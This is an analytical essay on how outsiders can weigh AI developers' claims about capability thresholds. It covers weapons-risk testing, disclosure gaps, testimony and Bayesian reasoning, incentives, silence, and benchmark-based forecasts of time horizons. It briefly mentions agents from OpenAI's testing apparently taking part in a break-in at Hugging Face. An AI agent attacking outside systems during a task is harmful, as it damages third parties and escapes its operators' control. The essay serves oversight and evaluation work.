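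| Shown | Time and computing limits on the RNA task, for the model and for people | Readers can ask whether the limits were fair |
| Asserted | Rare expertise is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons | The threshold depends on this, and no test of the model can confirm it |
| Asserted | The model lacks the strategic judgement and expert-level ideas that CB-2 requires | This rests on subjective assessments by possibly fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons |
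| Absent | How the RNA score changes with a larger computing budget | More computing might have raised the score |
| Absent | An outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities | Readers have only Anthropic's interpretation of the expert assessments |

On the RNA task, the model had a million tokens, a graphics processor and two hours of tool use. Human participants were told to spend at most two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, but the gap seems larger at the reviewers' own prices. Two to three hours of a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour costs $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times the $50 cost of the tokens, before counting the graphics processor.

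The cost ratio matters less than whether the model's score was still rising when the budget ran out. In the simulated network attack discussed earlier, models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The RNA task may not behave the same way, and the reviewers admit they can't be sure the budget held the model back. But Anthropic could settle the question by publishing scores at several budgets.

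Readers should also check which version of the model produced each result. The card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive safeguards than those of Fable 5.1. It also mentions a separate "helpful-only" version without safeguards. If Mythos 5.1 refused some questions about weapons, its score would understate its ability.

METR tested the model for a different threshold, so outside testing was evidently practical. The reviewers were therefore troubled that Anthropic disclosed no such testing for chemical and biological risks. They still agreed that the model probably had not crossed CB-2. Their conclusion seems fair given the public evidence, but it depends heavily on a few experts' opinions and on Anthropic having drawn out the model's full ability.

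### How much companies disclose

The three reports that Reed and colleagues chose were among the most detailed of their time. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, though only one made the first assessment of Gemini. The three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. For seven of the 23 criteria, no report met the minimum. At least one report met it for each of the other 16, and at least one earned full credit for each of eight of those.

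Reporting on individual tests was worse. OpenAI met the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met 11 of 23 for its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19 for its best. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving, so these figures are a poor guide to any card from 2026.

Developers can score much better on broader ratings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models under 23 headings, with safety evaluation worth 25% of the total and critical risk 20%. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. These scores don't contradict Reed and colleagues, because the atlas covers a model's documentation as a whole, whereas STREAM concerns the details of each test. A company could do well in the atlas and still omit its elicitation methods.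 Finding the information can also take a lot of work. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, including 97 for usage information alone.

Some companies published very little about their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that works on AI risks, records that Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for weapons risks but gave no details or quantitative results. A reader can't tell from this how close Meta's model came to any threshold.

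The safety frameworks also have gaps. In the study by Stelling and colleagues cited earlier, the median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used unmeasurable words like "severe", discussed earlier. Even an excellent system card can't make up for a poorly defined risk tolerance.

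### Why developers withhold details

The most serious reason for withholding detail is that publishing it could help an attacker. This justifies removing the names of pathogens, laboratory steps and methods of defeating safeguards, but not the number of questions, the confidence intervals or the number of experts who took part. Developers can usually publish even a dangerous question with its sensitive parts blacked out, so that readers can still see how hard it is.

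Developers have good reason to keep most of a test private, because questions could leak into training data, but publishing a single example does little harm. Commercial secrecy can justify withholding prompts, specialised software and data used to adapt a model for testing, since all of these might help a competitor. It is a weak excuse for not disclosing which version the developer tested or whether safeguards were on.

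When a detail really is sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and print that body's statement in the card. The developer then loses no credit for the omission. A report may also lack detail because companies often test models on tight commercial schedules, but readers then have no substitute for the missing information.

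Secrecy also gives developers little reason to omit what result would have changed their conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal for reporting tests, suggests that developers publish a hash of a private plan. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. A developer could publish the hash before testing and show the plan to a reviewer afterwards to prove it had not rewritten the plan to suit the results. It could still cheat by publishing hashes of several plans and revealing only the most convenient one, so it should have to disclose them all.

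*Evaluation Cards* also asks developers whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results. STREAM grades only the tests that appear in a card, so a developer could run ten tests, publish the four most reassuring, and earn full marks for each. A reader who relied on the score alone would not know about the other six.

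## Deciding how far to believe the developer

Even a system card that met every criterion in STREAM would leave outsiders relying on the developer's word. If the developer reports that testers removed a model's refusals and ran it ten times, readers have to trust that they did. Philosophers call such evidence testimony. How much a developer's statement should count depends mostly on how likely the developer would have been to make it if it were false.

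### Whether trust needs a reason

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker. David Hume holds in *Of Miracles* that people believe testimony only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. He lists grounds for suspicion, including witnesses who contradict each other or have an interest in what they claim. Nearly every AI developer that assesses its own model has such an interest.

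Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, thinks that listeners should always assess a speaker's trustworthiness, which she divides into sincerity and competence. Listeners may assume sincerity as long as they stay alert for signs of deceit. But they may assume competence only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. Whether a model could help build a novel weapon is not such a subject, so on Fricker's view, a judge who had no doubts about a developer's honesty would still need evidence that the developer was able to find out.

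A developer can sincerely make a false statement about its own system. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) points out that Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in five days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing. If a journalist had asked OpenAI during those five days whether its agents had attacked anyone, the company could have sincerely said no.

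Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, believed that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Even great liars, he wrote in his *Inquiry* of 1764, speak the truth a hundred times for every lie. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) quotes these passages, along with C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992), which argues that "Jones told me" can be as good an answer as "I saw it" when someone asks how you know something.

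The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a modern version of this view: listeners are justified in believing a speaker unless they have a reason, not outweighed by others, to think the statement is false or unlikely to be true. The entry also describes Coady's objection to Hume's side, which is that checking whether people generally tell the truth would be circular because you would have to rely on what other people tell you.

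Someone judging an AI developer faces a small version of this problem, because the employees and reviewers who could confirm the company's account are also giving testimony. Fricker replies that listeners only need grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion, not testimony in general. A workable rule for an outsider is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word, even if it depends on someone else's.

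The two sides disagree less when the speaker has a stake in the answer. Reid thought that even the worst people lie only when something tempts them, and a developer whose launch depends on a verdict of "not crossed" has an obvious temptation. A follower of Reid or Coady could begin by believing the company but should treat its stake as a reason to investigate. Fricker would not believe the company about a difficult technical matter until she had evidence of its competence. The two sides would therefore disagree most about a developer with no record and no obvious motive to mislead, which is unusual.

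Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, objects that Fricker overestimates how much monitoring helps. He argues from research on lie detection that people who monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness are about as reliable as people who trust blindly. This is a good reason to ignore how candid a chief executive sounds in an interview. It is a weaker objection to examining the company's incentives, its past statements and the penalties it would face for lying, because none of these requires judging anyone's manner.

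### Calculating the effect of a statement

Hume's test for a reported miracle is to ask which is more probable: that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a calculation. Let C mean that the model has crossed the threshold and S that the developer made a particular statement. Then:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

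P(C) is the prior, the probability the judge gave to a crossing before hearing the statement. P(S | C) is the probability that the developer would make the statement if the model had crossed the threshold, and P(S | not C) is the probability that the developer would make it if the model had not. The result is the posterior, the judge's probability of a crossing after hearing the statement.

Suppose the prior probability that a model has crossed the threshold is 0.30, and that the developer will say "not crossed" with probability 0.95 if it has not crossed and 0.40 if it has. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have crossed and 700 have not. The developer says "not crossed" for 120 of the 300 and 665 of the 700, so 120 of its 785 denials are false. A denial therefore lowers the probability that the model has crossed from 0.30 to 120/785, or about 0.15.

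The developer says "crossed" in 180 of the 300 cases where the system has crossed the threshold and in 35 of the 700 where it has not. Hearing "crossed" therefore raises the judge's probability from 0.30 to 180/215, or about 0.84, whereas a denial halves it to about 0.15.

The likelihood ratio, P(S | C) / P(S | not C), measures how strong each statement is as evidence. The admission has a ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12, so it multiplies the odds of a crossing by 12. The denial has a ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so it divides the odds by only about 2.4.

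The 0.40 chance of a false denial includes both dishonesty and honest error. For example, the developer's tests might miss a real crossing 25% of the time, and the developer might deny 20% of the crossings they detect, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40. If the developer became perfectly honest but its tests did not improve, the posterior after a denial would fall only from 15% to about 10%, so a judge who has established that the developer is honest still needs to know how good its tests are.

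Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so it is worth trying several values. This table keeps the prior at 0.30 and the chance of a false admission at 0.05:

| Chance of a denial if the model has crossed | Probability of a crossing after a denial | Probability of a crossing after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4% | 89% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 84% |
| 0.80 | 27% | 63% |

Two judges who disagreed about how far to believe the developer could thus read the same denial and put the probability that the system has crossed the threshold at 4% and 27%. Whether either figure is high enough to act on depends on the standard of proof.

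### Reasons to overstate and understate

Developers benefit from claiming that a system has reached an impressive level, because customers will pay more for the most capable model, investors will value the company more highly, and researchers will want to work there. Their suppliers can benefit too. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived" after Astra's launch. OpenAI itself did not call Astra AGI. Nvidia sells the chips on which such models run, and Huang's post also mentioned 400,000 more of them coming online.

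The engineer treats OpenAI's restraint in not calling Astra AGI as a telling sign that it isn't. This is some evidence, since OpenAI could have gained prestige from the claim. But the company might also have stayed quiet because claiming AGI would attract regulators, or because nobody agrees on what the word means.

Developers also have reasons to deny a crossing. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers when they block legitimate requests. A crossing can delay a launch, or stop development under OpenAI's rules for Critical models. It can also attract regulation and lawsuits.

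Experts take these conflicts of interest seriously. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The two highest-rated statements were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). The experts also generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey records what experts expect and doesn't measure how often companies do this.

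Incentives can distort a verdict even if nobody lies. A developer that dislikes a result may search hard for flaws in the test, and find real ones, but accept a convenient result with less scrutiny. The judge can check whether the developer criticised its reassuring tests as severely as its worrying ones.

How much a claim should count depends on whether the developer gains by making it. Suppose a developer would gain a lot by announcing that its system had reached a celebrated level, and the prior probability that the system has reached it is 0.10. The developer will make the claim with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. The posterior is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.450), or about 0.17. The claim has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, because a developer in this position would often make it even if it were false. If the same developer admitted that its system had not reached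 the level, the probability would fall to about 0.01.

A developer's statement counts for more when it goes against the developer's interest, because there are fewer explanations for it. A company that says its system has crossed a threshold, and then has to delay a product, probably believes what it is saying. A company that says its system has not crossed the threshold and launches the next day might believe it or might just want to launch. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements because the speaker had a strong interest in not making them. The company can still be wrong, since its admission is better evidence that it is sincere than that it assessed the system competently.

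A claim that looks like an admission against interest may also serve the developer. "Our model is too dangerous to release" advertises how powerful the model is. OpenAI restricted Astra after rating it Critical, and later launched GPT-6 Cyber, for which a high cyber rating is a selling point. Precautionary designation (treating a system as over a threshold because a crossing cannot be ruled out) also makes a developer more likely to report a crossing that has not happened. If such motives raised the chance of a false admission in the first illustration from 5% to 20%, the posterior after an admission would fall from 84% to 56%.

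A company can also have opposite incentives with different audiences. It may want investors to hear that AI is transforming its research and regulators to hear that little has changed. Judges should compare the two statements and, if they conflict, give more weight to the one the company had more to lose by making.

### What makes lying expensive

Hume says we can fully trust witnesses only if they have a great deal to lose from being caught in a lie and the events were so public that any lie would be exposed. Large AI developers have a great deal to lose, since they depend on the trust of customers and governments, but they run most of their tests in private, where a lie is harder to detect. The penalty for lying therefore deters them less than it would if they were sure to be caught.

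American securities law provides some of the largest penalties. Rule 10b-5 prohibits materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, and it covers both private companies that sell shares and listed ones. Investors who sue under it must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about registration statements, which companies file before selling shares to the public. A company can be liable for a material misstatement in one even if it did not intend to mislead anyone.

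A specific factual claim in a registration statement is therefore better evidence than the same claim in an interview, which is one reason Anthropic's prospectus matters to the worked case later. But lawyers draft these statements with the penalties in mind. Writing that AI "could significantly accelerate" research exposes the company to much less risk than writing that progress has doubled, and it also gives anyone judging the threshold much less information. Securities law protects investors, so it may not cover a false statement about safety that would not matter to them.

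California's Senate Bill 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it discourages lying but does little about honest mistakes. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small compared with what a delay to a major model could cost. The law usually wouldn't cover a boast that a system is AGI, because that isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

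Whistleblowers make it more likely that a developer's false claims will be detected. The California law protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. A false test score that fifty engineers could recognise is harder to keep secret than a misleading summary by three executives. People assessing a developer's claims can therefore give more weight to a claim if many protected employees would know if it were false.

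A good track record also helps, but judges should check what kind of statements it contains. Fricker accepts that a speaker's past accuracy is evidence of trustworthiness, but she thinks it is better to work out why the speaker made this particular statement. If that explanation conflicts with the track record, she thinks the explanation should take priority. Ten accurate reports of routine benchmark scores are weak evidence that a company would admit a result that stopped a launch. Past admissions that hurt the company are much stronger evidence, as are prompt corrections of errors that outsiders had not noticed.

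### What silence means

When a developer says nothing about a threshold, that can be bad news, for a reason the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981. Suppose developers have private safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores more reassuring. They can stay silent, but they cannot publish a false score. If outsiders assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Those still silent now average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has a reason to publish, so outsiders should assume that a silent developer scored 0.

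This result depends on several conditions that often fail in AI. Outsiders must know that the developer has the information and be able to trust whatever it publishes. Publishing itself must carry no expense or other drawback for the developer. Outsiders must also know which results the developer would want to hide, and draw the right conclusion when it hides them.

Relaxing these conditions can have a large effect. Suppose the prior probability of a crossing is 0.30, and the developer has a perfectly accurate test, publishes every reassuring result and hides every worrying one. If outsiders know that the developer ran the test, they can be certain from its silence that the model has crossed the threshold. If there is only a 60% chance that it ran the test, the probability of a crossing after silence is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40), or about 52%. If the developer would also withhold half of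 its reassuring results, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the probability falls to about 38%, only eight percentage points above the prior.

A developer's silence can also suggest that it has not crossed a threshold. A developer that would love to announce AGI and has not done so has probably not reached it, at least by its own definition. But a developer that says nothing about a weapons threshold might have crossed it, since it would have had a reason to hide that. Silence about AI speeding up AI research is hard to interpret because a crossing would impress investors and worry regulators, so the judge doesn't know which result the company would have wanted to hide.

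Law and company policy also affect what a developer's silence means. A company preparing to sell shares may say little in public because securities rules restrict it. But if a company's own framework requires it to announce that it has crossed a threshold, its silence means that it either does not believe it has crossed or has broken its promise. The more likely the company is to keep such promises, the more reassuring its silence is.

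Judges can often learn more from a missing result by looking at what the developer published before. Suppose a developer reported the same biology test for three models and then left it out for the fourth. It knows how to run the test and was once willing to publish the results, so the omission is more suspicious than if the test had never appeared. The judge can then ask the developer why the test is missing. A refusal rules out simple oversight, though the developer may still have a legitimate security reason.

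### Repetition and independence

A developer may say "not crossed" in a system card, a blog post and an interview, and newspapers may then repeat it. This repetition can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model how reports from imperfect sources combine. Reports reinforce each other most straightforwardly when they are independent given the truth, meaning that if you already knew whether the model had crossed the threshold, hearing one report would not help you predict another.

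In the first illustration, one denial lowered the probability of a crossing from 30% to 15%. Two more denials of the same strength from independent sources would lower it to 7% and then 3%. But if all three came from the same company and relied on the same tests, the other two were almost certain to follow once the company had made the first, so the probability should stay at about 15%. A judge who treated them as independent would underestimate the probability by a factor of five.

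When a developer wants to protect a launch, repeating a claim adds very little evidence, because the developer would give the same convenient answer every time. Repetition can be more informative when an unreliable source answers at random, as in one of Bovens and Hartmann's models, because a source that keeps giving the same answer is then less likely to be guessing. A developer's later statement adds more if it relies on new tests, or if the company made it after its incentives had changed.

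Partly independent reports deserve partial weight. Two developers who reach the same conclusion about similar models could both be wrong if they used the same flawed benchmark. An outside body can also share some of a developer's interests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading laboratories, that would test models before release if the companies volunteered them. Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, objects that this would place measurement inside the institutions being measured. Such a body could still catch technical mistakes by running its own tests, but it would be less helpful if the worry was that the whole industry wanted a reassuring answer.

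The judge can avoid double-counting by tracing every report back to the people who observed the result. News articles that relay the same announcement count as one report. A newspaper interview with a second engineer who ran the tests adds some evidence, though the engineer and the announcement may still depend on the same data.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence analysts have a simple way to record these judgements. The Admiralty system, which began in British naval intelligence and which NATO countries later adopted, gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information:

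| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The grades are separate because the reliability of a source doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. For example, if a developer with an excellent record claimed a leap in ability that contradicted every outside test, a judge could grade the report B5. An anonymous post whose details two independent laboratories later confirmed could be F1. If the judge used a single grade, both reports might end up in the middle, and nobody could tell whether the doubt concerned the source or the claim.

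A source also needs different grades for different subjects. A developer may be very reliable about which version of a model it tested but only fairly reliable about how its model compares with a rival's. The machine-written Swedish report about Anthropic's policy might earn a D as a source, while the Financial Times report it relays might earn a B. The judge should grade the original if possible, since repeating the information does not make it more credible.

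One weakness of the grading system is that its labels have no fixed probabilities, so one analyst's "usually reliable" may be another's "fairly reliable". Analysts may also let their opinion of the source influence the grade they give the information. More importantly for AI, the source grade doesn't record the developer's interests. If a company graded B admits a crossing that would delay its launch, the admission deserves far more weight than a denial would. Judges should therefore note what the company stood to gain from its statement, and consider this when they estimate how likely it would have been to make the same statement if it were false.

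## Estimating a capability from other test scores and trends

Developers may publish nothing about the capability a threshold covers, but their models usually have scores from dozens of other tests, some run by outsiders. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a judge can use existing scores to estimate a missing one. The judge then relies less on what the developer says about the threshold, but still has to trust whoever reported the scores.

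### Why scores rise together

The same models lead on most benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, even though these seem to measure different things. Training a model with more computing power, better data and better methods usually improves nearly all of its abilities at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. One was general capability, and the other was a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, which was common among Claude models.

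A correlation can also be misleading because almost every AI score has risen over time. Two abilities that improved over the same years will correlate even if neither depends on the other, and the correlation could break down if a developer stopped improving one of them. The correlation is stronger evidence if, among models released at about the same time, those that do better on one test also do better on the other.

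### Building a capability index

A capability index combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2. A model with a capability of 2 would score 50%, one at 2.5 would score 73%, and one at 4 would score 98%.

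A computer estimates C, D and α together by adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link their tests.

The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses each model's highest score on each benchmark.

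The ranking does not depend much on Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) built a simpler index from a different mix of benchmarks and ranked 74 models in much the same order as Epoch AI's did, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical orders). This is good evidence that Epoch AI's index measures something consistent, but not that it measures the ability to build a weapon.

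### From an index to another ability

To estimate an untested ability, a judge needs models with both an index score and a direct measurement of that ability. A regression then finds the line that best relates the two. Ho and colleagues did this for METR's time horizons. METR finds a model's 50% horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

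They fitted the line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Individual benchmarks had a median R² of 0.62, and some, including the coding test SWE-bench Verified, predicted worse than guessing the average. One mathematics benchmark reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both scores, few enough that a high correlation can easily arise by chance.

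Even with a high R², the error for a single model can be large. The formula predicts a horizon of about 181 minutes for GPT-5, close to the 203 minutes in METR's later data. For Claude Opus 4 it predicts about 43 minutes, but METR measured 100. Small errors in the index also become large errors in the predicted horizon, because adding 0.2 to a model's score doubles the prediction. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 of each other.

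### How far a prediction can stretch

Judges usually want to know about the newest model, which scores higher than any model in the data. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, METR had not yet published a time horizon for it. Donahue (2026) fitted a line to 14 recent models in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* and predicted a 50% horizon of about 16.4 hours. Mythos scored 186.6 on his index, higher than the 177 scored by the best model in his data.

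Donahue published his data, so anyone can calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a new model's result 95% of the time if the line is right. On a logarithmic scale, the interval is:

prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here, s measures how far models typically fall from the line, n is the number of models, and t is a multiplier of about 2.2 for 14 models. The last term grows as the new model's score, x, moves away from the average score, x̄. For Mythos, the interval runs from about 10.6 to 25.4 hours. If a contract set a threshold at 20 hours, the best estimate would be below it, but there would still be about a one in six chance that Mythos had crossed it.

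The interval is only slightly wider for Mythos than for an average model in the data, because the formula assumes that the straight line continues. The bigger risk is that this assumption is wrong. Donahue tried six curve shapes on a larger set of 19 models and got predictions from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The curve that best fit the existing data gave the lowest prediction, so a good fit to past models was a poor guide to which curve to trust. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also found four growth models that fit METR's data equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

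Longer forecasts are much less certain. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and predicted a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even that range assumes the causes of past progress will continue.

### Models well behind the frontier

Indirect inference is safer when a model is clearly weak. If thorough testing has shown that a stronger model lacks a dangerous ability, a model that does worse on every related benchmark probably lacks it too.

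METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models trail the best, turns this into a rule. A developer can rely on cheap benchmarks if its model meets all of these conditions:

- It scores below the best models of a chosen date, such as early 2024, on every listed test of general ability.
- It scores substantially below those models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
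- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

A model that fails any condition needs full testing, but the failure doesn't show that it is dangerous. METR leaves the cutoff scores blank but lists reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57%. If a developer set its cutoff at 45%, a model that scored 50% would need full testing even though it did worse than both the experts and GPT-4o. This margin makes sense because, as METR notes, simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for dangerous abilities.

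After the full tests begin, METR would repeat them for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. It would also repeat them at least every six months, because new tools and techniques can make a finished model more capable. Some laws also use training compute to determine which models need closer attention.

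The rule depends on the quality of the tests on the stronger model. If those tests missed a dangerous ability, the same mistake could carry over to every model a developer clears by comparison. Developers also can't use the rule to clear a model like Mythos, because no stronger model has been shown to be safe.

### How fast Anthropic's index rose before Mythos

For thresholds about the pace of progress, the judge needs to know how fast an index is rising. Anterola and colleagues propose that a company crosses such a threshold if a model's score rises at least five times as fast as a baseline trend over at least three months. They chose five to match OpenAI's wording, but three months at five times the normal pace also adds as much extra progress as a year at Anthropic's doubled pace. The extra progress is (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 year's worth in the first case and (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year's worth in the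 second.

They applied the rule to Mythos Preview using Anthropic's own version of the index. The baseline is the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The rate from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos is (161 − 152) / 61 × 365, or 53.9 points a year:

| Earlier model | Rise in score | Days | Points a year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
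| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |

Only the comparison with Opus 4.5 covers at least three months, and neither multiple reaches five. Both exceed two, the multiple in Anthropic's acceleration threshold, but that threshold applies to a full year's progress and also requires that AI plausibly be a substantial cause of the increase.

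The result was closer to the threshold than the difference between 2.7 and five suggests. Over the 134 days, the index gained 16 points. The baseline trend would have added 6, so Anthropic made 10 points of extra progress. Either company's threshold would require about 16.4 points of extra progress, so Anthropic had made roughly 60% of the required amount.

A rate calculated from two points is very sensitive to small errors, especially over a short period. Anterola and colleagues had to read the scores off a chart. If each score in the 61-day comparison could be wrong by one point, the multiple could be anywhere from 2.6 to 4.0. If Anthropic had released Mythos 30 days later with the same capabilities, the multiple would have been 2.2. The baseline also uses only two models, although Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting a line to all of a company's scores.

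Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview uses a capability index based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one line to earlier models and another to later ones, and found that the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it put the break. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos, so its score has wide error bars. Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos look stronger or weaker.

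The slope also can't show what caused the increase. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives four possible explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it can't keep increasing at the same rate.
- The model learned general skills for long tasks, which will continue to speed up progress.
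- AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Any of the four causes could produce the same scores. Todd finds the first two most plausible, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was much larger. Even if AI did speed up the work, most of the speedup would have come from earlier models, because Mythos could not have helped before it existed. To establish the cause, a judge would need the company records described earlier.

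Whether progress looks unusually fast also depends on whether a model is compared with its developer's earlier models or with the whole industry. Todd reports an outside estimate that Mythos was on trend for the industry, but that estimate converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so it isn't independent evidence. Still, it shows how a company that had been behind could make unusually fast progress without the industry speeding up.

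### Checking a prediction against a measurement

Before METR published a time horizon for Mythos, Todd also estimated it from Anthropic's index, at about 40 hours for a 50% success rate and about 6 hours for 80%. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, gives 40.3 and 5.5 hours. Todd's figures match these, so a judge should count the two sets as one estimate. The line fitted for the 50% estimate had an R² above 0.99.

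METR published its results in May 2026:

| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's estimate | About 40 hours | About 6 hours |
| Donahue's estimate | About 16 hours | About 2.7 hours |
| METR's measurement | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

METR's 50% result doesn't show which estimate is more accurate, because "at least 16 hours" is compatible with both. The longest task in METR's tests takes a person 30 hours, so the tests could not have confirmed a 40-hour horizon. The 80% result is a better check. Todd's estimate was nearly twice the measured value, and Donahue's was about 13% too low.

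However, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR tested an early version of Mythos from February or March, while Anthropic's index scored the version launched in April. Britain's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests. If the launch version was also better at software engineering, Todd's estimate was closer than it looks, and Donahue's success is less impressive, because his score for Mythos also came from the launch version.

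The same post shows how much these predictions depend on the choice of tests. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic published a chart that apparently used 11 evaluations instead of 25. When the consultant repeated the regression with this chart, the predictions for Mythos fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours and from 5.5 to 4.6 hours, although Mythos had not changed.

According to Aigazine, an AI news site, Epoch AI used its index to predict horizons for three models released within about three weeks of each other in late 2025: 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figures, as Donahue lists them, were 3.7, 5.9 and 4.9 hours respectively. Gemini had the longest predicted horizon but the shortest in METR's figures, even though the index had an R² of 0.92 across all models. An index that predicts well across several years of progress can therefore still be poor at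 ranking the latest models, which a judge often needs to do.

### Whether AI progress as a whole has accelerated

A judge can be more confident about a change in pace if several measures show it over many models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) examined Epoch's capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared eight curves for each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date.

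They judged each curve by how well it predicted later results that weren't used to fit it. They fitted the curve to the earliest models, measured its errors over the next six months, then added the next model and repeated this. This is a stricter test than fitting all the data at once, since a flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly.

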